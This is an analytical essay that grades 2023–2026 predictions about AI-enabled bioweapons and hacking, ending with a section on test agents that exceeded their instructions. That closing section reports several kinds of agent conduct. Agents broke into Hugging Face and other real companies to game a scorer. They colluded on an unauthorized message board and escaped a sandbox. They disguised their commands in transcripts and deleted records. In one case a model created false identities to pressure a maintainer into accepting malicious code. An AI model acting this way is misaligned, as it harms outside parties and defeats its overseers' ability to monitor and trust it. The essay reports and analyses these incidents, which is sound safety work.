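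Help with only one step of a long procedure also adds little to the chance of finishing it. If a job has three steps and a novice has a 40% chance of completing each, the chance of finishing is 0.4³, or 6.4%. Raising the chance at one step to 60% raises the chance of finishing to only 9.6%. A model has to help with every difficult step before many more people finish.

It is unclear whether the models of 2026 have changed this. They appear more capable, but no one has published a repeat of the trial with them. Anthropic's September report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Opus 4 as having been well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous research. For the company's current models, it says the evidence is "no longer certain". This assessment concerns trained scientists, who can judge an answer and already know how to handle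 a pipette, so the obstacles that stopped the Boston students would matter much less to them.

### Forecasts of the tests and the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, they estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that this estimate rose to 1.5% if models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

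Most participants did not expect models to match the virologists before 2030, but o3 did so in a test in April 2025, before the institute published the study that July.

The institute then asked 77 people to predict the result of Active Site's trial, and this time the forecasts were too high. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report median forecasts of 12% success without models and 27% with them. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Generalists with strong forecasting records were closer, at 8% and 16%, though the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance.

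Together, the surveys suggest that people underestimated how fast models would learn to answer hard questions and overestimated how much those answers would help a beginner in the laboratory. Even someone who predicted the test scores correctly could have badly misjudged how much the models would help with laboratory work.

After learning the trial's result, the median forecaster lowered the estimated risk of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The second survey also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, and both surveys included laboratory accidents. Forecasters expected 7% of novices with models to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, they would raise their estimate of the outbreak risk to 0.7%. They would presumably not raise it further because an attacker also needs money, materials and a motive.

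### Known attempts at misuse

The public evidence of attempts comes almost entirely from the companies and from journalists' sources inside them. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI said most had asked about poisons. Experts who later reviewed the conversations judged some answers "deadly accurate", according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities. It says it reports requests when it finds a credible danger.

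These conversations show that the safeguards let some accurate answers through, but not how many of the people meant harm or whether the answers went beyond what people could find in a library. Citing the Journal's report, The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that OpenAI rated its next model, GPT-5, as high-risk in summer 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn. Employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release.

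Anthropic's September report describes five cases involving working scientists, most of them with apparent links to state programs. One customer of an illicit reseller wanted help with a grant application for research at what seemed to be a military institute. The research would make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. Another user spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Claude took about an hour to draft a third user's application for research on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The other two worked on toxins that could become either medicines or weapons.

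In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report, calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. But Anthropic said it was not asserting that the scientists intended harm, and that the cases were not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats". Similar research can lead to vaccines. In a separate 30-day check of users linked to adversarial states, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

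Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries, so the public can't check which interpretation is right. The cases do show that trained researchers in sensitive fields will disguise who they are to use these models.

### What the absence of an attack proves

The institute's estimates show that a short period without a rare event is weak evidence about its risk. If the higher risk of 1.5% a year had applied since April 2025, when o3 matched the virologists, the chance of no such epidemic by December 2026 would still be about 97.5%. With a risk of 0.3% a year, it would be 99.5%. Going without such an epidemic for that long would therefore barely favor the lower figure. It would take about 250 years without one to favor the lower figure by twenty to one.

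The absence of an attack is better evidence against the view that models would quickly make such attacks common. Amodei's testimony came close to that view, but he spoke of a "substantial risk" and gave no probability.

| Speaker | Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2023 | Access to GPT-4 is not enough to make a weapon | Borne out | Controlled studies found no clear benefit even for planning |
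| Amodei, July 2023 | In two to three years models may supply all the missing knowledge | Partly borne out | They outscored virologists on time, but gave novices wrong answers in the laboratory |
| Amodei, July 2023 | Many more people could then carry out large attacks | Cannot be scored | No attack is known, but he gave no probability |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It cannot rule out that Opus 4 significantly helps novices | Borne out | Even the later trial could not exclude a 2.6-fold gain |
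| OpenAI, July 2025 | It cannot rule out that ChatGPT agent gives novices meaningful help | Borne out | It had no definitive evidence either way, and the trial did not settle the matter |
| Neither company | These models will enable novices to make a weapon | Not borne out | Novices with similar models completed the core tasks no more often than those without |
| Experts and forecasters, 2025 survey | Models will not match top virologists before 2030 | Not borne out on timing | o3 did so in April 2025 |

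Both companies earned their grades by being honest that their evidence was weak, which took no foresight. Anthropic added its safeguards 22 months after Amodei's testimony, close to the start of his window, but this does not independently confirm his forecast because he runs Anthropic. None of the claims about attacks can be scored for scale or severity.

### How much credit the safeguards deserve

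The safeguards probably did little to prevent attacks by novices using the models of mid-2025. Active Site's participants worked with the safety filters off and still did no better on the main measure. In early 2025, Amodei found that DeepSeek's downloadable model had no blocks on biological questions, and there is no public record of an attack that used it. The difficulty of the work is enough to explain both the participants' results and the lack of a known attack using DeepSeek's model.

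Safeguards matter more for the stronger models of 2026, and the evidence on how well they work is mixed. Anthropic's filter blocked the requests about the mosquito-borne virus. It also kept the bird flu researcher on the company's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. But when Claude would refuse a request, the reseller's platform sent it to a competitor's model instead, and the platform's operator was back within days of a ban. The two toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered because Anthropic had built the filter to keep novices away from known weapons, and the people running these projects were experts working on new compounds.

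The precaution could still be worthwhile even if no one can ever identify an attack it stopped. Experts in the institute's 2025 study thought that safeguards on models, combined with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, could bring the yearly risk back from 1.5% to about 0.4%. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that reduction would save an average of 1,100 lives a year. This estimate depends entirely on the experts' guesses, and an unknown part of the reduction would come from the DNA screening.

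Anthropic now argues that filters are not enough for advanced biology and companies should offer advanced biology capabilities only to users whose identity and institution they have checked. Weber and Esvelt also want to limit access to approved users. Filters rely mainly on the content of a request, and a vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher may make the same request.

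## Claude Mythos Preview (2026): finding and exploiting software flaws

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to put on general sale because it considered the model dangerously good at breaking into software. Instead, it gave access to about 50 companies and other organizations so they could repair important programs before criminals had anything similar. Commentators soon compared the decision with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 seven years earlier.

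A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone do something its makers never intended, such as crash a computer or read private files. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw. An attacker needs both, and a model can be good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them.

### Hacking claims from 2023 to 2025

In January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT's release, the security company Check Point reported that members of criminal forums were sharing malicious programs they said they had made with ChatGPT. One member said his was the first script he had ever written. Check Point thought it was too early to say whether criminals would adopt ChatGPT widely. That March, OpenAI said in GPT-4's system card that the model could draft phishing messages and explain some software flaws, but was no better than existing tools at exploiting flaws and worse at finding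 new ones.

For a while, the companies' reports on misuse supported this view. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft described five state-linked groups that had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as translating documents and correcting code. OpenAI said GPT-4 offered such users only limited, incremental help.

By late 2025 the reports were more serious. In August, Anthropic said that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. In November it described an espionage campaign by a group it believed was working for the Chinese state. The group had directed Claude at about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, though it sometimes reported passwords that did not work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for anyone to check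 the account, a complaint they later repeated about Mythos Preview.

### What Anthropic said in April

Anthropic said in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

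The same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic gave more detail in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They tested the model and Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best public model, on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and found one finished the next morning. A thousand searches of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. The search that found the old flaw cost under $50, though nobody could have known in advance which one would succeed.

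Anthropic had not trained Claude Mythos Preview to hack. The model's skill came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, which suggests that any rival that builds a better programming model will also get a better hacking model. In a later post, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) said that the model's ability to assemble exploits into complete attacks had worried them most.

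Anthropic was less definite about harm. It wrote that such abilities "could" make attacks much more frequent and destructive, and that it would "not be long" before the abilities spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, but thought attackers might have the advantage in the short run if AI companies released such models carelessly. None of these forecasts included a probability or date.

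Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used open-source software. Anthropic offered them use of the model worth up to $100 million and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

### Alarm and doubt

On March 29, before Anthropic announced the model, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called it "a hacker's dream weapon" and reported that the company was privately warning officials that it made large-scale attacks much more likely in 2026. A private warning reported by others doesn't count as a public danger judgment by Anthropic. What the company published nine days later was more cautious.

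After the announcement, the think tank IAPS urged governments in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* to treat the model as a national security risk requiring urgent action. The programmer Simon Willison, who often criticizes AI companies' claims, titled his 2026 response *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, the newsletter writer foxphilip found opinions ranging from the view that damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars to the view that small open models could do much the same as Mythos.

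Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction to Claude Mythos Preview as "drama", according to *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the documents companies publish with their models are mainly advertising for customers and investors. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus quoted a skeptic who complained that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate the model and that it was unclear how much people had helped it. But Marcus also pointed out that AI doesn't need general intelligence to cause harm.

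The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He objected that almost none of the reported flaws had fixes yet and that Anthropic would not release details.

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose video about the model had struck some people as alarmist, gave one of the few numerical estimates. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he answered his own question with "I'm 50/50 on that." A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, but nobody can score this one because people disagree about what would count as overstatement.

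Like OpenAI with GPT-2, Anthropic asked the public to trust tests that most outsiders couldn't repeat. But Anthropic could point to specific flaws that other people had confirmed and fixed, whereas OpenAI in 2019 had only imagined misuse. Anthropic also let AISI, the British government's testing institute, try the model. It published a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, for flaws it couldn't yet describe, so that it could later prove it had already found them.

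### From withholding to general sale in nine weeks

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a successor. According to mythos.one, an unofficial website about the models, Claude Fable 5 went on general sale and passed high-risk requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Trusted partners could use Mythos 5, which had fewer of these safeguards.

The June sale was consistent with Anthropic's plan in April, when it considered the model too dangerous to release but said it eventually wanted to release models of this class with new safeguards. One safeguard was to pass requests for help with attacks to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. On a test of complete simulated attacks, Opus 4.8 succeeded 16.6% of the time, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%. A customer who asked Fable 5 for help with an attack would therefore get a model that succeeded less than half as often as Mythos 5, provided the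 filter recognized the request.

The timing is harder to defend. On May 22, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Eighteen days later, it began selling such a model. Outsiders can't tell from the dates whether its engineers had nearly finished the safeguards in May or Anthropic had lowered its standard. Anthropic still restricts the most advanced hacking help, and since October 6 it has offered security professionals three levels of access, depending on their work.

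### How capable the model was

In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review treats finding flaws and exploiting them separately, which resolves much of the argument.

Anthropic was right about exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on April 23, was about three months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two, partly because both models scored near the maximum on the tests they were looking at. Others were using results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 but much weaker than the version Project Glasswing's partners had.

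Outside tests also support Anthropic's judgment. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks. Testers later found the same for Kimi K3.

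The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in one version of Firefox, compared with 22 after its earlier work with Opus 4.6, according to Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026). The partners were also spending far more on the search, which may explain some of the increase. Epoch AI also cites a claim by the startup AISLE that small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognizing them was easier than finding them because AISLE already knew which flaws to ask about.

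Curl, a program for transferring data, is a better test because its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Of the five problems Mythos Preview reported, one was a low-severity security flaw, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools had. This supports Schneier's view for well-checked software, though curl is only one program.

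Mythos Preview may have helped most by reducing the time people spend on false alarms, because a model that can build an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's head of security, named this as an advantage in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Another person quoted there said the model could find more flaws with less careful instructions, which lowers the skill a user needs.

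The model was worse at judging how serious the flaws were. In April, contractors hired by Anthropic had agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

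### Why more reported flaws can mean safer software

When a company or researcher makes a flaw public, it usually gets an entry in a shared catalogue, the CVE list. Epoch AI (2026) counted the high- and critical-severity entries from 21 notable organizations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. There were about 1,550 in June 2026, more than three times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview, and about 2,500 in July. (Epoch AI had first put the June increase at more than 3.5 times, but later revisions to the catalogue raised the old record from about 440 to 490.)

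The rise continued into autumn and was not limited to big companies. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 8,491 high- and critical-severity flaws from all organizations in October 2026, almost five times as many as in October 2025. Microsoft's monthly update fixed 622 flaws in July. Ullrich's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (2026) was subtitled "The AI Apocalypse is Here", but reported that attackers had already exploited only two of them.

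These figures are a poor measure of danger because they can rise while software gets safer. Most of the flaws were already in the software, and publication often comes with a repair. Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws and a criminal searching at random would find five. If the program's makers find, fix and publish 60 first, the catalogue gains 60 entries, but the same search will find only two on average.

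That holds only once users install the repairs. Until then, criminals can learn from the entries where to look, and a model that builds exploits quickly leaves users less time to act. Epoch AI notes that the figures may also partly reflect greater interest in searching for flaws. The figures show that people are finding more flaws, but we have to look at attacks to learn whether harm has increased.

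### Exploited flaws in the first half of 2026

In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws whose exploitation first became known between January and June. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose 45%. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Using its own narrower list, Recorded Future found a larger increase, from 161 exploited flaws in the first half of 2025 to 215 a year later.

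It is less clear whether attackers have become faster. In Garrity's data, the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The median could fall even if attackers were no faster, because so many more flaws are being published that a larger share of those available to attackers are new. The number exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200, in line with 2024 and 2025.

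Exploitation was also speeding up before Mythos Preview existed. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its addition to the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5 during 2025. The three companies' figures aren't comparable, because they start from different lists. Recorded Future's median was 31 days, but its average was 564, because attackers still use some very old flaws.

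All these counts end in June, less than three months after the announcement, when few people outside Project Glasswing had used a model of this class for long. They are good evidence that there was no immediate wave of attacks, but weak evidence about what came later.

### Attacks by AI agents since the summer

Reports from the second half of the year are more worrying. In September, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) described a criminal whose agents stole thousands of login details in under six hours. In November, Google said that Russian-speaking hackers had carried out the first fully automated AI cyberattack, according to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026). Others had already called JadePuffer's July ransomware operation the first of its kind, so which attack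 came first depends on what counts as fully automated.

*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the flaws in Google's case already had fixes, so victims who kept their software up to date would have been protected. The attackers' tools also left plenty of traces. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes a case closer to what Anthropic feared. After a day of failed attempts, agents broke into a medical imaging program through a previously unknown flaw.

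That month, Switzerland confirmed its first five cases of cyberattacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Investigators are more likely to learn of attacks that succeed, so 80% isn't a reliable estimate of how often such attacks work. In December, Microsoft described an intrusion at an internet provider in which the attacker compromised three servers within 13 minutes and reached subscribers' records, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

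These cases establish that criminals now use agents for much of an attack, and that the agents are fast. They don't establish that the attackers had a model as good as Mythos Preview. Names such as Cairn and CyberStrikeAI, the tool in Microsoft's case, refer to software that directs a language model, and the model underneath could be any of several. Nor has anyone published a count of successful attacks that would show whether AI has made them more common overall. (OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face in July, but during a test and without a criminal directing them, so that case belongs with the next section.)

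### The November outages

Between November 11 and 17, failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA) disrupted email, banking and air travel. Many people online suspected a connection. The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, according to Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. The companies didn't link them to attacks either. In a separate incident that month, attackers broke into an unclassified CIA system, but the intrusion is not known to have involved AI.

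The outages therefore aren't evidence for the warnings about AI-assisted attacks, though the response to those warnings may have contributed to them. Organizations are hurrying to install repairs for flaws that AI has found, and a hasty repair can break a working system. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on such work. Carlini and colleagues had urged everyone to install repairs faster and predicted a difficult transition, but they were mainly worried about attackers.

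| Speaker | Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point, January 2023 | Beginners are making malicious programs with ChatGPT | Borne out on kind; scale cannot be scored | Later reports confirm such use, but nobody has counted it |
| OpenAI, March 2023 | GPT-4 adds little to existing hacking tools | Borne out | The state-linked groups caught by early 2024 used it mostly for chores |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Mythos Preview can match all but the best people at finding and exploiting flaws | Borne out on exploits; partly borne out on finding | It led the tests of exploits, but added little on curl |
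| Anthropic, April 2026 | Such abilities will soon spread | Partly borne out | GPT-5.5 came near within weeks, but downloadable models were still behind in July |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Attacks could become much more frequent and destructive | Cannot be scored | "Could" fits either outcome, and no overall count exists |
| Carlini and colleagues, April 2026 | Defenders will gain more in the long run | Cannot be scored | They gave no date |
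| Schneier, June 2026 | Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws | Partly borne out | The advantage is unclear, apart from fewer false alarms |
| Garrity, July 2026 (later) | The effect on attacks has been real but modest | Borne out for the first half of 2026 | Exploited flaws rose far less than published ones |

### Whether the head start helped

The length of the head start depends on the rival. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after the announcement, but it was well behind the version that Anthropic's partners had. Criminals who want a model without safeguards need one as good that they can download. In July, AISI estimated that such models lag by four to seven months, which would mean one equal to Mythos Preview arriving between August and November. Kimi K3, released in July, still fell an average of five steps short of Mythos Preview in the simulated attack. Defenders therefore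 probably had at least three months.

Their progress in that time varied greatly. Companies that repair their own code did well. Mozilla, for example, made 271 fixes. Open-source projects, whose software anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, did less well. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 of these projects and knew of repairs for 97, according to a dashboard quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

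The figures had improved only a little when Garrity checked again, almost five months into the project. Anthropic had 26,153 findings, and fewer than a tenth had reached a maintainer. Its public ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard showed 421. On either count, more than 98% had no known fix, though many of these will turn out to be minor or mistaken. The discrepancy between the counts makes the project hard to audit, so Schneier's complaint about missing details was justified, even though he was only partly right about the model.

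We can't yet tell from attack figures whether the head start prevented harm. By July, attackers had exploited one of the 126 Project Glasswing flaws in the CVE list. If they exploited flaws at the usual rate of 1.4%, we would expect about two, with a 47% chance of one or none. The result would look much the same whether or not the project had made these flaws less useful to attackers.

Flaws that several people find independently would provide better evidence. Garrity identified 18 that somebody had repaired before Anthropic reported them. If other searchers often find the same flaws within months, criminals with similar models probably will too, and each early repair matters more. If they rarely do, many of these flaws might have stayed hidden for years, and reporting them mainly created work. Researchers could also compare how attacks on the partners' software changed after April with the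 change for similar companies outside the project. They would need to know which repairs users had installed.

The losses from the delay were relatively small. Anthropic gave up about nine weeks of general sales of a model in this class, and its partners could use Mythos Preview in the meantime. Under the rule of weighing damage averted against losses from delay, even a small chance of preventing one major attack could justify the delay. The same argument would not support a delay of several years, because rivals would have released comparable models long before it ended.

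## Agents that exceeded their instructions (2026)

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and the British institute AISI disclosed that agents had attacked real companies or people during tests of their hacking skills, and Anthropic found similar incidents in its own tests. Nobody had asked for these attacks, whereas the criminals in the previous section wanted their agents to attack the victims. This section grades predictions of such behavior separately from predictions of the damage.

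### What people said before the incidents

Anthropic (2025) argued that its models of summer 2025 posed no significant risk of sabotage, using "sabotage" to mean autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. This reassurance was narrow, because an agent could break into a company and steal its records without contradicting it.

In April 2026 Anthropic published more specific figures in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of unofficial notes on the card, Anthropic's monitoring found that the model got around a restriction in less than 0.01% of its responses and transferred data without authorization in less than 0.0002%. Anthropic found no openly malicious actions, but it warned its Project Glasswing partners against deploying the model without monitoring. According to the AI Incident Database, Anthropic also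 disclosed in the card that the model had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment.

A rate per completion can make such behavior sound rarer than it is, because an agent may produce thousands of completions during one task. If each completion had an independent 0.01% chance of getting around a restriction, about 9.5% of tasks with 1,000 completions would include at least one case. The cases probably cluster in tasks where the agent is stuck, which would lower the share of tasks affected but make some tasks much riskier than average.

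METR, a nonprofit that grew out of the team that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, was less reassuring. In February and March 2026 it assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR's main conclusion was that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which would run without the developer's permission, but could not make them robust against an active effort to shut them down. The Decoder reported that METR also documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. METR was judging companies rather than a newly released model, so this wasn't a release-time judgment, but it rests on evidence from before the summer.

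AISI had tested whether four Claude models, including Mythos Preview and a preview of Opus 4.7, would secretly undermine safety research they were asked to do. None did so unprompted, according to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*. That finding may well be correct, but AISI was testing for sabotage, and the agents in the incidents that followed did harm while trying to complete their tasks.

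### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 8 OpenAI began hacking tests with tens of thousands of agents. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, the website for sharing models.

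The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. METR concluded that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas early reports said they did it to steal the solutions. The agents could already produce the required answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

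Agents that joined the attack had acknowledged in their reasoning that it was out of scope, so a misunderstanding of the task doesn't explain it. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated also contained small falsifications, in which an agent disguised a command it was running. Such falsifications make it harder to judge a model's safety by reading its transcripts.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, which had reached its production systems. METR studied the agents' behavior but did not assess the damage.

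For METR's inquiry, three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, though METR said it had noted any cut that mattered to its conclusions. The inquiry did not cover a later intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own systems.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

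OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests for anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and reported in September that it had found no other incident as serious.

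In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error in tests built by an outside company, Irregular, had left the connection open. The models also ran without the filters that normally block hacking.

| Model | What it did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abandon its task | Unauthorized access; Anthropic considers this case no more severe than the others |
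| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four runs | It took login details, gained access to several hundred rows of data and deleted records |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package | The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used stolen login details to enter a security company's database |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real | Unauthorized access |

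The public registry that hosted the malicious package removed it automatically in less than an hour. Detection was otherwise poor. By July 30 Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations affected by the first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. A developer that reports no such incidents may not have searched for them.

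The first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or one in 23,500, and all four involved seven of 481 million transcripts, or one in 69 million. Neither figure is a useful estimate of how likely an agent is to attack an outsider when it can, because most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access.

### AISI's test of Mythos 5

AISI's July test gives a more informative rate. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The institute had switched off the developers' filters and allowed internet access, as it usually did. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions in total against real people or organizations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%).

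These percentages may not apply to other tasks. Errors in some prompts made the exercise appear to have no permitted solution, and AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But some agents exceeded their instructions even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

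In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but said that several attempts nearly succeeded and that only people's vigilance had stopped them.

AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the activity began. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

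### Unintended actions on real websites

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed a milder set of cases. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide and described having seen someone near the scene, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The Philadelphia police, who received the tip, marked it as spam. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune and The Business Times reported in October.

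Anthropic found these cases during its own reviews and said they had "minimal real-world impact". It withheld the organizations' names, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily check that claim. It considered the cases significantly less severe than the summer's incidents, but some arose outside tests, while Anthropic's staff were using Claude for their work.

### Whether a false belief explains the attacks

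In July Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developer intends). The models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took this to be what they believed. It dropped that explanation within weeks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, attributed the incidents to both poor security and the models' willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had written.

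This change came from experiments in which Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript after editing the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, those copies were much more likely to identify the systems as real.

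UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

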